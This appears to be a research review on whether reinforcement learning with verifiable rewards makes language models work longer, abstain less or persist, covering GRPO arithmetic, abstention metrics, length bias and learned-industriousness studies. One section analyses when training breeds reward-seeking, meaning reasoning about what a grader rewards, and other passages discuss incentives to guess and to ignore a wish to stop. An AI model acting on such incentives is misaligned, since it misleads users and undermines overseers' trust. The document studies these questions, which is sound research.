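# Transfer of Effort and Persistence from Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

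## What is trained, and how effort and giving up are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to make it useful. Since late 2024, an important part of that further training has been reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. A response receives a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly released family of models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models trained this way are called reasoning models because they usually write out long working, the reasoning trace, before they answer.

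The problems in such training normally have definite answers, but the questions people ask models often do not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. A good response asks for the weight or points out that it is missing. If a model that has learned to work at competition problems until it has an answer also works longer on questions like this one, and is slower to admit that it does not know, then the effect of training has transferred, meaning that behaviour has changed on tasks unlike the training tasks. It would still be unclear what had transferred, because a taste for effort, a goal and a mere habit of answering could produce much the same behaviour.

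### One training step

Suppose a small model has to multiply 17 by 24. The training program makes it answer the problem eight times, with some randomness so that the responses differ. A checker compares only the final answer of each response with 408, not the working. Two responses end in 408 and get a reward of 1. Five end in another number and one ends in "I don't know", so all six get 0.

The program now compares each response with the group, whose average reward is 0.25. Most current training does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the "workhorse" of the field according to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. GRPO gives response *i*, out of a group of *G*, an advantage of

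$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *r* stands for reward and std for the standard deviation, here about 0.43. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Finally the program adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable, with extra terms that keep any single update small. Then it moves on to other problems and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of steps. Some researchers score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Know What You Know*, but the formula gives the same advantages either way.

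GRPO is slightly older than the name RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO uses a second model of similar size to estimate how well a response is going, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. DeepSeekMath still took its rewards from a learned scoring model, and the Tulu 3 developers used a checking program but trained with PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combined GRPO with a checking program at large scale.

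Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the two correct responses happened to check the multiplication twice, training makes double-checking more common, even though the reward wasn't designed to encourage it. "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong number, so training favors guessing over abstaining.

Nothing happens at all when the whole group agrees. If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight right, the standard deviation is zero and implementations set every advantage to zero. This is common. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. By their formula, a problem that the model solves one time in twenty produces a useless group about two times in three. So under plain GRPO a problem that the model never solves exerts no direct pressure for or against giving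 up, and whatever a model does on hopeless problems must come from what it learned on problems it sometimes solved, or from other training. (Variants differ here: Zhao and colleagues penalise the responses in an all-wrong group.)

This procedure can produce long traces without any reward for length. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a required format. Its responses lengthened steadily, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Response length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

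### Three routes to a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement alone, from a base model trained only to predict text. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement, because the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a cleaner check, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on an older 7-billion-parameter model, released before the first reasoning model came out. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model.

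In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reproduce, token by token, 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. A long trace or a high score doesn't show whether a model was trained by reinforcement or by distillation.

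DeepSeek-R1 was trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Its developers first trained it on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning. They next trained it on further examples, including writing and other non-mathematical text, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning in which learned models of human preference supplied some of the rewards. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning has become the dominant approach, according to the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

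These routes matter because a distilled model has never received a reward for its own attempts. If it labours over an unanswerable question, it may be copying its teacher's manner, and it cannot have learned to value effort by being rewarded for it. Some evidence suggests that distilled models copy their teachers incompletely. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises a study by Y. Hu and co-workers that compared the length of models' traces with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for teachers trained with RLVR and 0.34 for their distilled students.

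Comparisons of released models rarely isolate the effect of the training signal, because two models may also differ in reasoning style and computing budget, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. One comparison in the abstention benchmark of Kirichenko and colleagues is between a distilled DeepSeek model and the ordinary Llama model it was built from, which measures the effect of imitation. Another follows Tulu 3 through its successive training stages, the last of which is RLVR. Only the Tulu 3 comparison bears directly on the effect of verifiable rewards.

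### What length measures

The usual stand-in for effort is response length, measured as the average number of tokens per response. Different models split text into tokens differently, so careful studies count every response with the same tokenizer, as *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) does.

Trace length is related to problem difficulty. On competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Trace length is also related to human effort. Hu and Wang gave six kinds of reasoning task to two of OpenAI's open models and found that trace length correlated with human response time in all six, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar relation on tasks that required inferring the best explanation, even after controlling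 for question length. The relation mostly disappeared with invented words, for which *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human response times.

In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), trace length appeared to follow a maze's complexity when the maze resembled the training examples, but not when the maze was of a less familiar kind. The paper concludes that length reflects distance from the training data. This complicates the study of transfer, which by definition involves unfamiliar tasks, because a long trace may show only that the task is unfamiliar. Giving a model the same questions before and after RLVR helps only partly, because RLVR also changes what is familiar to the model.

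More tokens do not mean better reasoning either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. The average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. Overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning without improving its answer, could explain this, but so could hard questions that draw long, wrong responses. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation for logic puzzles, where token counts mainly tracked difficulty. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the share of tokens for which the model's internal prediction settles only in the last layers of the network. This share had an average correlation with accuracy of 0.69. However, they calculated each correlation from only five groups of responses, and for one model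 on one test the new measure's correlation with accuracy was −0.66.

Capability is probably the most serious confound. Checking work helps only if the model can find its mistakes. In DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models, responses grew longer but also repetitive, and accuracy hardly improved, while larger models turned the extra length into correct answers. When length and accuracy rise together, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, length alone cannot show whether the model became more willing to work or better able to benefit from it. Token counts also miss part of what effort means in humans, who generally find hard thinking unpleasant and avoid it when they can. They give no evidence that writing is unpleasant for a model.

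A response stops when the model produces its end marker, when it reaches a length limit, or when outside software cuts it off. Only the end marker reflects the model's own behaviour. User settings do not necessarily control length either. Hu and Wang switched their two models between low, medium and high "reasoning effort" and found that token counts on arithmetic barely changed. They infer that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training determines how much a model writes on a given problem.

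### Abstention, accuracy and calibration

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the question has none or because the model does not know it. It differs from refusing a harmful request. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses uncertainty, or identifies what the question leaves out. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which they made by deleting necessary facts from mathematics and science problems.

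Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are appropriate. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A model that declines every question has 100% recall, so studies should report both figures, or the F1 score that combines them (67% here).

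Both figures depend on what counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to decide, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. That is accurate enough for large differences but unreliable for small ones. Benchmarks also usually label a question as answerable or unanswerable regardless of which model is being tested. The dog's dose is unanswerable for everybody, but whether a model should abstain on an obscure historical date depends on what that model knows, which a benchmark of unanswerable questions does not test.

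Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish declining to answer from inventing an answer, because both score zero. Calibration partly fills this gap by measuring whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers either ask the model for its confidence or estimate it from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Zhao and colleagues do the latter, averaging the negative log-probability over all the tokens in a response. This average mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about phrasing. Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model abstains when its confidence is low, since a model can accurately report 10% confidence and still answer every time.

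### Three claims and three explanations

People who say that reasoning models "don't give up" may mean longer reasoning, less abstention, or persistence after failure. Longer reasoning means that a model writes more before it answers. Less abstention means that it more often commits to an answer at the end. Persistence after failure concerns whether it tries again, changes its approach, or stops once something has visibly gone wrong, for example when its program fails a test or its proof runs into a contradiction.

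Longer reasoning, less abstention and greater persistence each need separate evidence. When asked for a dog's dose without being told its weight, a model can reason for 10,000 tokens and properly abstain because it needs the weight, or it can name a dose in one line with hardly any reasoning. A long trace in which no attempt fails is not evidence about persistence. Measuring persistence takes a task with recognisable failures, a record of what follows each one, and enough room to continue.

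If RLVR does produce one of these changes on unfamiliar tasks, three explanations are possible. The theory of learned industriousness, developed by the psychologist Robert Eisenberger for animals and people, holds that rewarding hard work makes effort itself less aversive and more rewarding, so it spreads to other tasks. The goal-based explanation is that the model represents an outcome, such as a finished task or a high score, and persists because it expects persistence to bring that outcome about. The answering-habit explanation is that training has strengthened a general style of working through a question and answering it, without making the model value effort or pursue a goal.

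## What a correctness-only reward favours, in theory

Under a correctness-only reward, a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This rule is enough to work out how training affects guesses, abstentions and long traces on the training problems, but the effects on other questions also depend on how learning from one prompt changes the model's responses to others.

### Guessing and abstaining

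In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guessing is the right policy under correctness-only grading if the only aim is a high score. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. In general, a guess with chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct.

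The result changes once errors cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose *c* points. The average score of a guess is then

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of *c* = 1 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and with *c* = 3 only above 75%. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when *c* = 1 and loses 0.6 when *c* = 3. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* first, then set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) They want benchmark designers to state the threshold in the instructions, since a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been given.

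Penalties discourage guessing only if an abstention scores higher than an error, so a grading program that also gives −1 to "I don't know" leaves the incentive to guess unchanged. A penalty can also be too large. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. With *c* = 1, it loses 0.4 points per guess on average, so its best policy is to decline every problem, including those it could have learned to solve.

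Kalai and colleagues mainly blame benchmarks. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who pick models by such scores will tend to pick models that guess, whatever reward they used in training. RLVR links grading to guessing more directly because it uses the same kind of grading as the training signal. Something similar can happen with agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a formal model of how selection shapes agents, includes a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Such a scorer rewards going ahead in every situation, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

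The proof that guessing scores better than not answering applies only when some possible response would be marked correct. This condition matters for transfer because questions with no answer don't meet it. Nobody can calculate the dog's dose without its weight, so a program that graded that question correctly would give 0 to both an invented dose and a request for the weight. The incentive argument therefore explains why a model would guess on hard questions, but not why it would guess on unanswerable ones.

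### One correct answer in eight

On a hard problem, one response in a group of eight might be correct. The average reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven about −0.38.

Suppose four of those seven are wrong numbers and three are "I don't know". The wrong numbers score no better than the abstentions, but the correct response was also an attempt, and it raises the average advantage of the five attempts to +0.23. The update therefore makes attempting more likely overall and abstaining less likely. The table compares this with a reward that subtracts a point for errors and gives abstentions 0.

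| Group of eight | Response | Advantage, correctness-only reward | Advantage, errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 "I don't know" | Correct | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| | Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| | "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| 7 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Wrong | 0 | −0.38 |
| | "I don't know" | 0 | +2.65 |

With the penalty for wrong answers, a single abstention among seven errors is reinforced as strongly as a single correct answer is under the usual reward. Without the penalty, all eight responses receive the same reward, so the group has no effect on training.

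Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. When only one response in eight is correct, it triples that response's advantage, from 0.875 to 2.65. When half the group is correct, it only doubles each correct response's advantage, from 0.5 to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Training will therefore strengthen whatever tends to produce the rare successes on hard problems, whether that is long, persistent attempts or lucky guesses.

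The direct pressure against abstention may be quite weak in practice. If a model says "I don't know" in one out of a thousand responses to mathematics problems, only about one in 125 groups of eight responses contains an abstention for training to discourage. There is no direct pressure on unanswerable questions, because they are normally absent from the training set. Even if one were included, every response to it would score the same because there is no correct answer to match. So when training experiments find that RLVR makes a model abstain less on unanswerable questions, the model must have generalised from problems that had answers.

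### Why responses get longer

A correctness-only reward does not penalise length. If another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 51%, the longer response gets a higher average reward. A penalty of 0.02 points per thousand tokens would reverse that. The main constraint on length is the token limit, since a response that reaches it before giving an answer usually scores 0. Training can therefore favour longer reasoning because it helps a little, without the model coming to value effort.

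GRPO's original formula also affects response length, regardless of whether length helps. Every token in a response has the same advantage, but the formula averages over the response's tokens, which divides the weight on each token by the response's length. In the group above, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.38, so each token gets a push of −0.0019 if the response has 200 tokens and −0.00019 if it has 2,000. For a correct response, the corresponding values are +0.013 and +0.0013. Training therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

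Liu and colleagues regard dividing by the number of tokens as a mistake in the formula. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The update that raises the average reward therefore adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by their number.

By the same arithmetic, a bare "I don't know" of ten tokens gets −0.038 per token, 200 times the penalty on each token of a failed attempt that runs to 2,000. So when the group contains a correct answer, the length term discourages quitting early much more than failing after a long attempt. It would hardly discourage a model from abstaining after 2,000 tokens of work. This follows from the formula, but Liu and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than abstentions.

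Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of rewards. Responses lengthened under both methods as reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept lengthening after the gains in reward had slowed, which Dr. GRPO prevented. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because it removes two terms at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term, though that term is the obvious cause of a difference concentrated in wrong answers. Responses still lengthened somewhat under Dr. GRPO, so the length bias can't fully explain long traces.

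The bias affects implementations of PPO as well as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Early reports described long reasoning emerging from PPO training, and this programming convention may have caused some of that length.

Other work also suggests that wrong answers drive much of the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method led to longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. The effect can be small at first. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at about 212.

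The effect also depends on the starting model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that under GRPO a Qwen base model's wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones and its training was unstable. Training was stable for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses to the same prompt varied less in length and so received more even weights.

By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presented the correction as a standard fix for runs in which outputs get longer without becoming more accurate. A long trace from a recent model may therefore have a different cause from an equally long trace from an early 2025 model, and comparisons of released models seldom show which formula the developers used. The correction seems to matter less for accuracy. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning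 Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected formula, its conclusions about performance held.

### Traits that spread with correct answers

Selection can change traits that nobody selected for. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) compare this to a process they studied in language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training spreads or suppresses it even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it.

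They describe the process with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how much of it a given response shows, and *ω* is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The last term covers cases where the same response scores differently after the update, which can happen when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network. For traits of the text itself, such as length, this term is zero because the same text has the same length before and after the update. Only the covariance then remains, so a trait spreads if the responses that show more of it tend to become more probable.

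Suppose 100 typical responses to a problem include 50 long ones, of which 30 are correct, and 50 short ones, of which 10 are correct. One update multiplies the probability of each response by *ω*, which is 1.15 for correct responses and 0.9 for wrong ones. The share of long responses becomes 0.30 × 1.15 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.525. This rise of 2.5 percentage points equals the covariance between *ω* and being long. If 20 of the long responses and 20 of the short ones had been correct, the share would have stayed at 50%. Abstentions are never correct, so if five of the 60 wrong responses were abstentions, their share of all responses would fall from 5% to 4.5%.

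A correctness-only reward will make responses longer if, on each problem, longer attempts succeed more often than shorter ones. Training changes how the model responds to a prompt but not which prompts come up, so when some responses to a prompt become more likely, others to the same prompt become less likely. Length may still look harmful across a whole test, because the model may give long, wrong responses to hard problems.

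In their main text experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D, but the reward depended only on choosing the correct option. They varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10% to 90%, then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were almost unaffected. The change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

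This was a striking change after only 100 updates, but following the hint raised reward directly, whereas floppy ears spread only because they accompanied a trait that was selected. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much as choosing at random. When the hint was right only 25% of the time, following it gave no advantage, and the habit didn't develop. Long reasoning could spread in either way. It may produce correct answers, or it may merely accompany another habit that does, such as setting out a problem in full. Its covariance with reward is the same in both cases, so to separate them researchers would have to change the length of the reasoning while leaving everything else alone.

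The test was also only a modest test of transfer, because the wrong hints came with arithmetic questions much like those in training. The equation cannot predict transfer. It is an identity that holds for any update, whatever its cause, and *ω* can be calculated only after the update. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way of accounting for changes rather than forecasting them. Even if the covariance exactly matched the loss of abstention on unanswerable questions, that would not explain why an update computed from multiplication problems had changed the response to a question about a dog.

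One of their simulations helps locate the missing explanation by replacing the language model with a table that has a separate entry for each of 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. A trait that tends to accompany high-quality responses spreads through the table as expected, but each update changes only the entries for prompts in the current batch. If such a table had an entry for the dog's dose, no amount of training on mathematics would change it. Transfer occurs in a language model because the same parameters produce all its responses. The reward does not determine how far that transfer goes.

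The starting model also matters, because training can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, wrote "wait" and rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also explores how training depends on the starting point, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

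The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a partial method of forecasting that combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. The model's developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Those gains were in things the developers had chosen to reward, so forecasting how mathematics training changes abstention elsewhere would also require a measure of transfer.

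### Varied training and reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* sets out a toy model of when training produces reward-seeking, which is behaviour that depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper's central quantity is transfer between tasks. Reward-seeking is one possible form of the goal-based explanation of persistence. For example, a model might keep working on a problem because it has inferred that graders give nothing for unfinished work.

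The toy model sorts responses into those that include reasoning about how to earn reward and those that don't. In any one environment, meaning one type of training task, the average reward is

$$R = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where *q* is the share of responses with reward-seeking reasoning, *a* is their average reward and *b* is the average reward of the rest. Training raises *q* whenever *a* is greater than *b*. Both kinds of response also improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model produces them, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. Since *q* starts out very small, the ordinary responses get nearly all the practice. In a single environment reward-seeking takes over only if it starts with an advantage that the ordinary skill is slow to erase, or if its own skill improves exceptionally fast.

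Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking over local tricks. A trick such as checking the last digit of a product helps only with multiplication, while working out what a checker will compare may help wherever there is a checker. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each gain in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment and none of the gain in local tricks does. Training on 50 environments then strengthens reward-seeking in each of them 25.5 times as fast as training on that environment alone (1 + 49 × 0.5), while each local trick improves at the same rate as before. Reward-seeking can then become common before the local tricks do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and in the simulations the relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

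With these numbers, the effect holds even if the training budget is fixed. If developers spread that budget over 50 environments, each local trick gets a fiftieth of the practice it would have had alone, but reward-seeking still gets about half. By this reasoning, training only on competition mathematics should produce less reward-seeking than training that also includes programming, games and web tasks.

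Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make arguments of this kind testable. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against several training pipelines.

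Training runs may not meet the toy model's assumptions. *Physics of RL* describes several of them as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not improve responses that also reason about reward. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn reward-seeking, which may not be worthwhile if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill anyway. How often real training favours reward-seeking has to be measured, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an openly documented model.

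Even if the assumptions hold, training would favour general strategies as a class, and reward-seeking is only one of them. The same commenter noted that arithmetic probably carries over well between tasks without being reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that several different motives would earn equally high reward, so selection wouldn't particularly favour a desire for reward itself.

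The same mathematics applies to a model's habit of working until it has an answer to submit. Under a correctness-only reward, this habit helps with algebra, programming and logic puzzles, so varied training should strengthen it too. The model can have the habit without holding any belief about a grader or finding effort rewarding.

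## Rewarded effort in animals and people, and the rival explanations for models

Animals and people usually avoid effort that brings no extra reward, a tendency psychologists call the law of least effort. For example, a rat learns to take the shorter of two runways, or to press the lighter of two levers, when both lead to the same food. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, accepted the law but argued that past reward for hard work can make effort less aversive. If something similar happens in language models, training on hard mathematics could make them work harder on other tasks.

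### How effort could become rewarding

A bell that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, and psychologists call it a secondary reward. In Eisenberger's theory, the sensation of effort likewise gains some reward value and becomes less unpleasant when hard work repeatedly ends in reward. Pressing a heavy lever and solving a hard sum feel alike to some degree, so the change carries over from one task to the other. Rewarding easy work has the opposite effect, because it attaches value to low effort.

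A simple formula captures the idea:

$$V = R - kE$$

Here *V* is the net value of a task, *R* its reward, *E* the effort it takes and *k* the unpleasantness of each unit of effort. Suppose a rat can get two pellets for a hard press (*E* = 3) or one pellet for a light press (*E* = 1). If *k* is 0.6, the hard press has a net value of 0.2 and the light press 0.4, so the rat presses lightly. If training lowers *k* to 0.4, the values become 0.8 and 0.6 and the rat switches. When both presses earn one pellet, however, the light press has the higher value for any *k* above zero. Eisenberger likewise expects his trained animals to prefer the easier of two tasks with equal rewards. Only a negative *k*, meaning that the animal likes effort, would reverse that preference.

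The theory also predicts that transfer will be uneven. In one of Eisenberger's studies, schoolchildren with learning disabilities who earned points for reading accurately went on to produce more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading fast made up stories faster. Transfer also depends on context. College students looked for differences between cartoons for two experimenters, one of whom wanted five differences per pair and the other only one. They later wrote longer and better essays if the demanding experimenter set the essay. Students who trained on a mixture of anagrams, mathematics and perceptual problems also wrote longer and better essays than students who did the same number of trials on one kind of problem.

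### Transfer from one task to another

A rat with a stiff lever has to press harder, but it also makes more presses per pellet because it often presses too weakly. To control for this when testing the theory, Eisenberger and his co-workers paired each rat on a stiff lever with a rat on a light one. Whenever the first rat pressed too weakly, the second had to make an extra press for its food. Both groups then went to a runway where running back and forth had earlier earned food but no longer did. The rats from the stiff lever kept running at a substantially higher rate, even though both groups had made the same number of presses.

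An experiment with college students used the same kind of pairing to separate effort from success. One group worked on complex anagrams. Each time a student in this group solved one, a paired student got a simple anagram, and each time the first student failed, the paired student got one with no solution. Both students had the same record of successes and failures, but only the first had succeeded through hard work. A third group only read the solution words. The students who had worked on complex anagrams then persisted longest at unsolvable perceptual puzzles.

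*Transfer of persistence across behaviors* (Eisenberger et al., 1979) studied depressed patients on a psychiatric ward. To establish a baseline, a staff psychologist asked 12 patients to sort data cards and thanked them for each set they finished. A ward attendant then asked two groups of these patients for help with cleaning and maintenance on eight to ten occasions. The attendant expressed approval to one group after every four or five tasks and to the other after each task, while a control group followed the usual ward routine. When the psychologist asked for help with the cards again, the patients who had done several tasks per approval sorted for longer and finished more than the other two groups. They stayed ahead through four sessions, although their output declined.

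With 12 patients in three groups, a few unusual people could have produced this result. The patients in the successful group had also done several times as much work for the same number of approvals, so the activity itself may have helped them. A second experiment in the same study has the same problem. Eleven children with learning disabilities earned tokens for learning words, and those who had to learn more words per token later did more work in mathematics and handwriting.

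Persistence is also an ambiguous measure, because an animal may only have learned that reward takes a lot of work. Eisenberger credits this objection to the psychologist Howard Rachlin and answers it with an experiment on choice. Rats could earn two pellets by pressing a lever hard or one by pressing it lightly, and were well practiced at both. Some then had to run back and forth five times for each pellet in a runway, some only once, and others received free food there at matching times. When returned to the levers, only the rats that had made five trips per pellet chose the hard press more often than before, and they did so for 12 sessions. They already knew how many pellets each press earned, so a new belief about the need for work is unlikely to explain the change. A weaker dislike of effort explains it better, though Eisenberger allows that animals may also learn that reward takes a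 lot of work.

### Paying people for mental effort

Most older human studies rewarded people for completing hard tasks, so they could not separate the effect of rewarding effort from the effect of rewarding success. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tried to reward effort itself in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (PNAS, 2022). In their laboratory experiment, 121 students at a German university watched a series of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. After each of 15 blocks, they received between 1 and 60 cents.

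In the experimental group, payment rose with the difficulty of the block and with how forcefully the participant's heart contracted, which the researchers used as a measure of mental effort. The control group received amounts drawn at random from the same ranges. Accuracy hardly affected pay in either group, because participants only had to get half the responses in a block right, which they did in 99.89% of blocks.

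Everyone then moved on to 50 addition problems and chose their own difficulty, from level 1 to level 5, knowing they would get no money or feedback. The group that had been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how good participants thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but not quite significant without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

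Five online replications, with a total of 1,457 people, based payment on the difficulty of each block because the researchers couldn't measure heart activity remotely. Two of the five found a significant effect on their own. In the pooled data from all five, people paid for harder blocks later chose harder sums, by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). The effect is small, but the training lasted only about 12 minutes.

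With no money at stake, the formula predicts that anyone who dislikes effort will choose level 1, yet the untrained control group chose levels near the middle. Boredom may explain this. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) points out that people often look for harder work when a task is too easy. A preference for harder tasks is therefore evidence of effort training only if it is stronger than a comparison group's.

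People's choices don't show whether they enjoy the effort. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with 194 participants and recorded the activity of a facial muscle involved in smiling. Each control participant received the same payments as someone in the experimental group, but in a random order. On unpaid sums afterwards, people whose pay had depended on their effort showed more activity in this muscle after finishing a problem, especially a hard one. This suggests they took some pleasure in the effort, or at least in having made it. The researchers excluded 11 people from the experimental group and only three from the control group, mostly for technical reasons and misunderstandings, and this imbalance weakens the comparison a little.

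Transfer between physical and mental effort has less support. Eisenberger describes a 1981 experiment in which students rewarded for pressing a pad hard later solved anagrams faster than students who had pressed it gently, but he calls the evidence preliminary. *A Test of Learned Industriousness in the Physical Activity Domain* (2014) assigned 80 inactive young adults to high or low physical effort or to high or low mental effort, then measured their persistence at a mental task. The two mental-effort groups improved equally. Contrary to the theory, the high physical-effort group persisted less than the low physical-effort group, by about half a standard deviation. The paper acknowledges that fatigue from a single bout of intense exercise could have hidden a benefit, but that wouldn't explain why high mental effort didn't increase persistence at a mental task more than low mental effort did.

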